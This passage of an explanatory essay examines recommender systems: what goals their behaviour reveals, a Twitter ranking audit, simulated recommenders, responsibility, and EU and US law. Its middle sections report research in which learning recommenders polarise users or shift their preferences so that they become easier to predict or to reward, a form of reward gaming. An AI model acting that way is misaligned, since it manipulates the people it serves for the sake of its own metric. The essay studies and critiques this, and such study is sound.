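which simplifies to *c* > 2*w*. An observer who sees A on a cook's screen learns that the system values a click more than two minutes of viewing. But the value could be three minutes or three hundred, and only other pairs of videos could narrow it down. On a real platform, an outsider would also have to know which videos the system had rejected and how likely it thought each click was.

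Some goals cannot be told apart by observing the system's behaviour, however many videos the site has. If advertisers pay a fixed amount per minute of viewing, the choices that maximise viewing time also maximise revenue, so the software's behaviour fits the company's aim and the training objective equally well. The two goals would favour different choices if advertisers started to pay more for cooks' time than for chess players' time and the system had to divide a limited number of places between them.

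### What engagement ranking selected on Twitter

A recommender trained on engagement (clicks, replies and similar reactions) might also give users what they want, since people often engage with things they like. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023.

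A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, which partly controls for the person's choice of whom to follow. If the ranked tweets are angrier than the newest ones, that choice can't fully explain the difference. Participants then rated the tweets in random order.

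| Ranked tweets compared with newest tweets | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

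Milli and colleagues expected Twitter's ranking to make people happier and less angry, because companies test whether rankings bring users back. People who read the ranked tweets were slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. They slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but not the political ones. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site when tweets were ranked.

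For political tweets, the ranking's behaviour does not fit the goal "show people what they say they want". The results also do not show that the ranking pursued anger for its own sake. Earlier studies had found that emotional and hostile tweets get more engagement, so a system that maximised engagement would select them as a means to that end. To test whether anger was itself a goal, researchers would have to check whether the ranking kept selecting angry tweets after people stopped reacting to them. The audit cannot show this because it compared the ranking's selections at only one time.

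Milli and colleagues also tested a different objective. They reordered each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. The new list was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Nobody chose that pattern as a goal, so even a system that gave people what they asked for could have an effect that neither they nor its designers intended.

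The test offered only twenty tweets to choose from, half of them selected by Twitter's own ranking, so it is weak evidence of what a platform could find in its whole catalogue. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. X has since rebuilt its ranking system, so these results apply to an earlier one.

The audit also could not measure what people believe after weeks or months. Gauthier and colleagues, who compared X's two feeds, and Stray and colleagues, who tested alternative rankings, did measure this and found small changes at most.

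### Conflict between a recommender's goal and its user's

When someone keeps scrolling through tweets they would rather not see, the recommender may be working against them. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* proposes a definition based only on behaviour. A system is *adversarial* to a person if it acts as though it were maximising a measure that depends on the person behaving contrary to their own higher-order goals. These are goals that people choose on reflection and pursue over time, such as good health or a career.

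Suppose Ana wants to be asleep by eleven because she has an exam in the morning. If a video site gains viewing time by keeping her up until one, it is adversarial to her that evening, even if it has no information about the exam and nobody at the company wants her to fail. On Saturday, when she wants to watch videos until one, the same site with the same objective can help her. This kind of conflict therefore depends on the person and the occasion as well as the training objective.

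Crook's definition requires evidence of what Ana wants other than what she does. If we inferred her goals from her behaviour alone, staying up would show that she preferred to, and no recommender could ever work against anyone without force. But the survey in the Twitter audit asked about individual tweets, so it can show that people engage with things they do not want to see, but not that doing so interfered with goals like Ana's.

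Crook rates a recommender trained on viewing time high on goal-directedness but only low to moderate on autonomy, because it acts only when a user prompts it. It would still be autonomous by Cristianini and colleagues' definition, which includes responding to users among its requirements. Crook thinks the combination of high goal-directedness and limited autonomy is itself a risk. People recognise agents partly by their bodies and their ability to start moving on their own, so they may not notice that a recommender they see only as a list of videos is pursuing a goal.

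### Simulated recommenders that change their users

A recommender can also improve its results by changing its users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a system that engineers judge by how well it predicts clicks. The system can learn to make better predictions or make its user base more predictable, by changing what users like or driving some of them away.

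On the two-video site, with 100 cooks and 100 chess players, correct matching gets 110 clicks from 200 visits, a rate of 0.55. If all the chess players leave, the site gets 60 clicks from 100 visits, so the rate rises to 0.60 while the number of clicks falls by almost half. Driving chess players away would therefore help a system that maximised the click rate but harm one that maximised the number of clicks.

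Krueger and colleagues wanted to know when a learning program would exploit such an opportunity, so they built a test simple enough to work through by hand. A program repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each of which averages zero. The best prediction for a single round is zero for both. However, if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other will be exactly zero in the next round and so easy to predict. The bad prediction adds at least 0.25 to the average squared error now but removes an error equal to the other number's variance in the next round, so it can lower the total error if that variance is more than 0.25.

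With ordinary training, which considered only the current round's error, the program made the honest prediction. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many copies of a program, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts their settings. Copies that made the next round easier scored better and so multiplied, and the programs often learned to make the bad prediction. Both kinds of training used the same measure of success, so someone who knew only that measure could not have predicted which goal the program would pursue.

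The researchers found a similar pattern in a simulated news recommender. Population-based training made users' interests change sooner, faster and further. They tried to prevent this by moving the programs between copies of the simulated world, so that no program stayed long enough to benefit from the changes it caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied programs that engineers deliberately train to account for future rewards. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward. A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1 sets how much each reward counts compared with one a step earlier. They simulated a political-content recommender trained this way. It consistently learned to polarise its simulated users with early recommendations,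 because content that suited their new views then succeeded more reliably.

The two-video site can show when this pays. A chess player clicks on B half the time, so showing B on every visit is worth 0.5/(1 − γ) clicks in total. Suppose that showing A once turned the chess player into a cook. The site would get only 0.1 of a click on that visit, but 0.6 on every visit afterwards, which makes

0.1 + 0.6γ/(1 − γ)

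Converting the chess player gives the larger total whenever γ is above 0.8. At γ = 0.9, for example, it is worth 5.5 clicks, compared with 5.0 for leaving them alone. If γ is 0, the system counts only clicks from the current visit and always shows B.

The program can learn this without representing people's opinions. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who click on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest and the other because friends appear in the pictures. The recommender has identical records for both, but they will react differently to an article about national politics. Recommendations can change the students' opinions, which affect what they click on next. A program that only counts clicks can therefore learn that certain early recommendations lead to more clicks later.

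Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried to predict how a recommender would change users' preferences before anyone used it. They compared the predicted changes with changes they considered safe. Their points of comparison included users' initial preferences and the preferences users would have developed from random recommendations. They then trained recommenders with a penalty for moving users too far from these. In simulation, users' preferences stayed much closer to the safe ones with the penalised recommenders than with the others.

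### What the simulations leave open

These simulations show that a learning method can exploit changes in users if such changes are possible and improve its performance. The researchers set how easily the simulated users change, so the results don't show how easily real people do. Krueger and colleagues say that the shift in users' interests happens "by construction", and Kasirzadeh and Evans describe their simulation as much smaller than a real recommendation problem.

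The result can depend heavily on γ and on how often showing A converts the viewer. Suppose that in the chess player example, showing A works only some of the time. If γ is 0.9, the recommender gains by trying only if a single attempt has more than a 44% chance of working. If γ is 0.99, a 4% chance is enough. Whoever builds the simulation chooses both numbers, and can therefore make the recommender manipulative or harmless.

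Data from real users would help, but Carroll and colleagues point out that nobody has a direct record of human preferences to check the estimates against. Researchers can test whether their model predicts what people click on, but to infer preferences from clicks, they also have to assume something about how people choose. Two models can predict the same clicks and still imply different preferences.

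It's also unclear how closely the simulated learning methods resemble those of any particular platform. X's published formula scores each post by the reactions it is likely to get, which is closer to γ = 0 than to the long-term planning in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation. But companies also compare versions of their ranking on real users and tend to keep those that bring people back. This resembles population-based training, except that people run the competition. A version that happened to make users easier to keep might win, even if its model predicted only immediate reactions and nobody had thought about changing users. If so, the software and the engineers' tests together would have favoured the change, and inspecting the model's objective would not reveal it.

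Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on a real platform suggests that a feed can shift opinions, but not that the recommender selected posts because they would do so. To show that, researchers would need to know whether the recommender would have selected different posts if opinions had not shifted. The company that runs the platform would be best placed to test this, since it could retrain its model on data that excludes the later benefits of each selection.

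### Recommenders that take their goal from the user

So far, the company has set the recommender's goal, while the user has provided evidence about their preferences. Newer systems built on language models let users state a goal in their own words, such as planning a week's holiday on a fixed budget. Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Information Seeking*, call a recommender "agentic" if it contains a language model that can plan and act using tools and memory. Such a system interprets the request, splits it into smaller tasks, searches for options, checks them against the budget and revises its suggestions as the user replies.

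They rank recommenders on a scale of autonomy.

| Level | Type | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Passive | Rank items from a fixed catalogue |
| 1 | Conversational | Answer requests in a chat |
| 2 | Retrieval-augmented | Look up the user's history or facts about items before answering |
| 3 | Tool-driven | Choose and run tools such as search engines and ranking models |
| 4 | Single planner | Break a goal into steps, check the results and change the plan |
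| 5 | Several agents | Divide the work among specialised agents that coordinate with one another |
| 6 | Society of agents | Hypothetical |

The scale measures how many kinds of action a system can take and how far it can plan. An ordinary video recommender would be at level 0, although Cristianini and colleagues count it as fully autonomous because it chooses its own suggestions. In Castelfranchi's terms, a system gains executive autonomy as it moves up the scale, but a level 5 system can still get all its goals from someone else.

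Research on these systems is growing quickly. Lin and colleagues found about 30 papers from 2024 and about 90 from 2025, and more than 40% of the papers they reviewed concerned level 4. These counts do not measure how many people use such systems. Lin and colleagues also stress that many of the systems still end by giving the user a ranked list.

Who sets the goal depends partly on what the language model controls. In some designs, the language model translates the user's request into search terms or filters, and an ordinary recommender produces the final ranking. If a user asks for a laptop under $1,000 and 40 models qualify, the user's goal limits the choice to those 40. The recommender then ranks them according to the objective the company trained it on, and if that objective is revenue, it may put the laptop with the highest profit margin first. In other designs, the language model makes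 the final choice and uses the ordinary recommender as one of its tools. The company's objective then has less direct influence on the result, but the company still decides how to train and instruct the language model.

The user could instead send their own agent. *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (Sun, 2026) considers personal assistants that shop for someone across several platforms. The paper argues from examples and reports no experiment, but it separates three goals that are easy to confuse. The person wants a light laptop with a long battery life. The agent looks for a laptop that meets criteria it can check, such as a weight under 1.2 kg and at least 16 hours of battery life. The platform wants sales and revenue.

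An agent like this could compare platforms and ignore the countdown timers and attractive layouts that shops use to influence people. Sun expects platforms to adapt by trying to infer more about the user from the agent's request. Sellers might also write product descriptions to satisfy the agent's checks. The conflict between the user's goal and the platform's would then continue between two pieces of software.

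The agent can also pursue the wrong goal when the platform has no influence on it. If the user asks only for "a reliable laptop for work", the agent might buy the cheapest one with decent reviews, although the user carries it to work every day and would have paid more for a lighter one. The user set the goal, but the agent had to decide what "reliable" meant and how much price mattered. The company that trained the agent influenced those decisions, even if it never considered laptops.

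Unlike a training objective, a goal given in words can lapse as soon as the user gives it up. If the user says they no longer need a laptop, the agent can stop looking at once. Castelfranchi would still deny that the agent had adopted the user's goal unless the agent had its own motive for helping.

Sun expects people to delegate shopping more readily than entertainment, because a laptop is just as useful if an agent chose it, but people have to watch a film themselves to enjoy it. Video sites would then continue to serve people directly, many of whom arrive without a definite goal. Even if YouTube let people describe what they wanted, thousands of videos would fit a request for "something relaxing", and the company's objective would determine which one appeared first.

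## Where the system ends and who answers for it

Counting the company that sets a recommender's goal as part of the system can change whether the system is classified as autonomous or heteronomous. Similarly, Cristianini and colleagues call an excavator heteronomous on its own but autonomous together with its driver. The digging is the same either way, but the driver is an external controller if the system is only the machine and a component if the system includes him.

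Almost any heteronomous system becomes autonomous if we widen its boundary to include whatever chooses its actions. An assembly line, for example, chooses its own actions if the system includes its managers. Conversely, if we leave out the part that chooses, the rest is heteronomous. A thermostat is autonomous, but the boiler it switches is heteronomous, and so is the part of a recommender that only displays the chosen video.

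However, a person left out of a system's description is still there. An excavator is heteronomous while a driver works its levers, but when the cab is empty, nobody chooses its actions. Cristianini and colleagues seem to overlook this difference when they write that a recommender's central algorithm is "not capable of goal-driven behaviour on its own". That would be true if there were no viewers, because nobody would click on anything. But viewers outside the system's boundary still watch and click, and the software can use their clicks to do better than random choice.

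### Four boundaries for one recommender

The narrowest boundary includes only the ranking software. Viewers are then part of its environment, and their clicks are information, like the temperature for a thermostat. An employee who picks a video by hand is an external controller of that selection, and so is a group of spammers who push one. The software chooses nearly everything else, so it is autonomous for most of its selections, under a goal that the company set from outside.

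Counting the viewers as part of the system, as Cristianini and colleagues do, makes their clicks internal events. But an autonomous system's choices must depend on its interactions with its environment, and most of what used to be the environment is now inside the system. If the catalogue never changed and viewers had no life away from the site, the system would respond to nothing outside itself, like a door on a timer. It meets the requirement because people upload new videos and because viewers' lives away from the site affect what they click. Someone who has just bought flour may start clicking on videos about bread.

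If the boundary also includes engineers and other staff, an employee's decision to promote a video or change the ranking weights counts as the system's own choice. The claim that no other system, including the designer, controls the recommender becomes easier to defend, but only because the designer is now part of the system. Managers outside the boundary can still set the system's goal.

The widest boundary also includes the managers and owners. They set the goal, so the system now has goal autonomy as well as executive autonomy. But it is now a company together with its customers, which is not what most people mean by a recommender.

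| What the system includes | Who could control a selection from outside | Where the goal comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking software | Staff who promote a video, spammers, advertisers | Outside |
| Software and viewers | Staff who promote a video, advertisers | Outside |
| Software, viewers and staff | Managers who order a particular video, advertisers | Outside |
| All of these, with managers and owners | Advertisers, or a court that orders a video's removal | Inside |

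The excavator changes from heteronomous to autonomous when the system includes the driver, because he chooses every movement. The recommender is autonomous under all four boundaries, because in each case nobody outside the system chooses most of the videos. This supports Cristianini and colleagues' classification, which does not depend on counting the users as part of the system. Their claim that the goal comes from outside does depend on the boundary, because it is false for the widest one.

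### Whether one boundary is the right one

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist Herbert Simon suggested a way to find natural boundaries. He observed that many complex systems consist of parts whose components interact strongly with one another but only weakly with those of other parts. He imagined an insulated building whose rooms are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the temperature is uneven, it evens out first among the cubicles in each room and only later between rooms.

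By this standard, the natural boundary encloses both the software and its viewers. YouTube's figure is 80 billion signals a day, or more than 900,000 a second, so even a company that adjusts its weights daily intervenes only once for every 80 billion signals. Cristianini and colleagues tend toward the same view when they quote the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, who wrote that a system's stability "belongs only to the combination" of its parts.

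But frequency of interaction does not measure influence, since one edit to a weight can reorder everybody's feed. The result also depends on the period chosen, as it did for deciding who controls X's feed. And a rule based on frequency would include Ana in the system if she watched every night but exclude a neighbour who visited once a month, although the software treats them the same way.

Legal identity gives a sharper line, since a company has a name, accounts and an address for a summons. But companies can merge or split without any change to what appears in the feed. Regulators also sometimes hold a company's owners responsible. As Fabbri (2026) explains in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, the European Commission addressed its December 2025 fine to X's main EU company, two holding companies above it and Elon Musk. It reasoned that the "provider" of a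 service can consist of several legal entities that form a single economic unit, or even include a controlling shareholder. It borrowed this approach from competition law, which presumes that a firm that owns all of another's shares has decisive influence over it unless the owner can show otherwise.

The Commission therefore drew its boundary according to who had control. That is sensible for deciding whom to fine, but it cannot help decide whether a recommender is under external control, because drawing the boundary already requires knowing who controls it.

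A third possible boundary is the interface through which the parts communicate. Cristianini and colleagues point out that the rest of a ride-hailing system can work the same whether a person or a robot is driving the car, as long as the car responds to requests in the standard way. Interfaces separate viewers from software, but they also separate candidate selection from scoring, and the scoring model from the program that displays the result, so they give too many boundaries to single one out.

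None of these tests picks out one correct boundary, and none needs to, because the right boundary depends on the question, as it does when researchers test whether a recommender is goal-directed. The danger is moving the boundary halfway through an argument. If an excavator cuts through a gas pipe, the autonomous system of excavator and driver did it, but the driver cannot use that description to avoid questions about where he was digging.

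### Responsibility without a driver

Cristianini and colleagues ask who is responsible for the behaviour of an autonomous social machine. They suggest the users, the designers, the participants and the system itself as possible answers, but do not choose between them. They explain that the question is hard because these systems are "not under the control of a driver", and cite as evidence that social network companies struggle to prevent certain content from circulating.

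The philosopher Andreas Matthias had argued from a similar observation in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody is responsible for some of the harm done by machines that learn from experience. In his view, people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do in each new situation. If the machine had followed fixed instructions, somebody would have been responsible for the harm. For a recommender, the argument would be that no employee chose or could foresee the video that harmed a particular viewer, so no employee is to blame.

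The reply is that the company had other kinds of control, since it chose the objective, put the system into use and could have stopped it. If somebody started an excavator and left it to run across a building site, its owner could hardly use the lack of a driver as an excuse. Cristianini and Scantamburlo lend this reply some support when they observe that automatic incentives can shift power over a social machine to wherever its reward function is set. If so, the lack of a driver means that control has moved, partly to the people who write the reward function.

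The argument from lack of control also requires that foresight of individual cases be the only kind that matters. Suppose a site makes a billion recommendations a day, and one in 100,000 does serious harm. That is an average of about 10,000 harms a day, with a standard deviation of 100 if the harms are independent. Nobody can say who tomorrow's victims will be, but on most days the company could predict their number to within 2%. A company that knows such a figure and carries on has decided to accept that much harm.

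A company may not know the figure at first. Cristianini and Scantamburlo discuss university rankings, which began as a way to make universities accountable to the public. According to the sociologists they cite, universities hired "ranking managers" and changed their internal rules to improve their positions. It would be harsh to blame the first publishers of a ranking for this, since they told no university to do it and may not have expected it. But once they knew about the effect, keeping the formula was a decision, because they could change it.

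Any company can switch off its recommender, but it may be unable to remove one kind of harm and keep the rest of the service. Cristianini and colleagues suspect that the features that make a social machine profitable may also make it hard to control. How far this difficulty excuses a company depends on the harm. The 2024 experiment on X removed most hostile political posts from view, but nobody has an equally direct way to remove posts that will slowly make a particular reader more anxious.

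The three kinds of control are not quite enough for responsibility either. A telephone company chose to build its network and could shut it down, yet few people would hold it responsible for a threat that one caller makes to another. The recommender differs because it selects videos that users did not ask for and shows them to further the company's objective. A site that only returned the video whose exact title a user typed would be closer to the telephone company.

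The other candidates for responsibility are weaker. Each ordinary user has too little influence to be held responsible, though people who coordinate to promote a fraud are responsible for doing so, and whoever makes a harmful video is responsible for it. Holding the system itself responsible would achieve little, because software has no money to pay fines or compensation. If the system includes its viewers, blaming it would also mean partly blaming the victim.

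### Duties for platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 defines a recommender system as a "fully or partially automated system" that a platform uses to suggest information or decide its order. A platform therefore has the same duties no matter how many items its staff pick by hand, as long as part of the process is automated.

Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance, and describe any options users have for changing the parameters. The article does not require platforms to disclose the numerical weights, so a company could comply without publishing the figures missing from X's code.

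Stricter rules apply to the largest services, those that 10% of the EU's population visit each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The Commission added Reddit and Roblox to this group in August 2026. Article 34 requires companies in this group to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks that their services create for society, including how their recommenders contribute. They must then reduce those risks under Article 35, for instance by adapting the recommender. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, which is automated analysis of a person's data to predict things such as their interests.

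Article 34 covers risks from a service's design and from how people use it, including deliberate manipulation. The company therefore has to study a system that includes its users, but the Act places the duties and fines on the company alone.

The Commission's main steps so far that concern recommenders or led to a fine include these:

| Date | Company | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | X | Paid check marks, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | Fine of €120 million |
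| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design, including the recommender | Preliminary finding |
| May 2026 | Temu | Assessment of risks, including those from its recommenders | Fine of €200 million |
| July 2026 | Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary finding |
| November 2026 | TikTok | Effects of the "For You" feed | Preliminary finding |

Neither fine concerned the explanation of parameters or the feed without profiling. Fabbri reports that X gave paying subscribers' replies more visibility, but this came up in the case about check marks, which the Commission considered deceptive. Private parties have used Article 38, however. The Dutch group Bits of Freedom sued Meta, and in October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered the company to stop returning users in the Netherlands to the personalised feed after they had chosen one without profiling.

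The European Commission fined Temu, a Chinese online marketplace, for failing to examine its own system properly. Jahangir (2026) reports in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* that the Commission had an independent organisation buy products from the site, and a very high percentage of the phone chargers failed basic safety tests. The Commission had to prove only that the company had underestimated the risk, not that anyone at Temu had chosen to recommend a dangerous charger. Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first assessment, from 2024. In October the EU backed the company's plan to fix the problems, according to Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026).

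In the cases about addictive design, the European Commission has asked for changes to the whole service. Isola (2026) argues in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* that such design comes from the combination of interface features, users' data and algorithms rather than from any one component. In February the Commission took the preliminary view that TikTok should phase out endless scrolling, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender. In July it told Meta to disable autoplay and endless scrolling or risk a fine of up to $12 billion, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU*.

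Announcing the February findings, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, stated the principle behind these cases, that the Act "makes platforms responsible for the effects they can have on their users". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, quotes TikTok's reply that the findings were "categorically false". He adds that a fine could reach 6% of the worldwide turnover of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. A 6% fine on the $186 billion that ByteDance reportedly hoped to earn in 2025 would be about $11 billion.

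TikTok's dispute with the Commission in November came closest to being about who controls the feed. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more of it the feed supplies, even if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. TikTok answered that it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see, dpa-AFX reported in *TikTok gefährdet mentale Gesundheit*. The Commission thought the "not interested" button was not enough to change the feed. If the button works poorly, users who keep seeing such videos have not really chosen them, even though the recommender responds to their behavior.

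These findings are preliminary, and TikTok can still contest them. dpa-AFX reported that the Commission had not fined the company under the Act since opening its first case against it in February 2024.

### Who made the selection in American law

In the United States, who counts as the author of a selection matters much more, because two legal protections depend on it. The First Amendment protects a company's own speech from government interference. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided.

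*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote users' posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, also explained that a company expresses itself when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own content standards, as Facebook does in its main feed. The majority expressly left aside feeds that respond only to how users behave online.

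Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately about such cases. If people at a company decide to remove a certain kind of post and build an algorithm to find it, she thought the First Amendment protects their decision. She was less sure about an algorithm that simply shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also asked what would happen if a platform's owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it only to remove hateful content. If the tool decides what counts as hateful, it is unclear whether a human has made the expressive choice that the Constitution protects. She left these questions undecided, but her examples differ in how much the company delegates.

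Two months later, a federal appeals court treated a TikTok recommendation as the company's own speech. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (Third Circuit, 2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter, Nylah Anderson, died attempting a "blackout challenge" from a video TikTok had recommended. The lower court had dismissed the case under Section 230 because another user made the video. The appeals court revived much of it. It reasoned from *Moody* that if a platform's curation is its own expression, then the recommendation was TikTok's speech, and Section 230 covers only other people's speech. The court noted that the result might have been different if Nylah had searched for the video. It did not decide whether TikTok was liable for her death.

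The decision depended on who made the selection, but the court did not ask whether that was an employee or the software. It attributed the algorithm's choice to the company. This is in tension with *Moody*, where the majority avoided saying whether a feed that only follows users' behaviour expresses anything.

Other courts have disagreed with the Third Circuit. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalise the killer. The Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred her claims, because arranging and sorting other people's posts is part of publishing them, even when an algorithm does it. In *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a New York appeals court voted three to two to dismiss claims against several platforms over the racist shooting at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022. The majority reasoned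 that Section 230 protected the companies if the recommended posts counted as other people's speech, and that the First Amendment protected them if the recommendations were their own speech.

On that reasoning, a company can claim a recommendation as its own expression and still not answer for the harm the recommendation causes. But the dilemma holds only if every recommendation is somebody's protected speech, and Barrett had questioned that.

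The Ninth Circuit took up her doubt in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2025). California had forbidden platforms to give children personalised feeds without a parent's consent, and NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, asked the court to block the law. The judges declined to block the feed restriction for all platforms at once. They reasoned that whether a feed expresses a company's views depends on how its algorithm works. A platform that wants its feed protected as expression may therefore have to show a court how much of the selection its own people decided.
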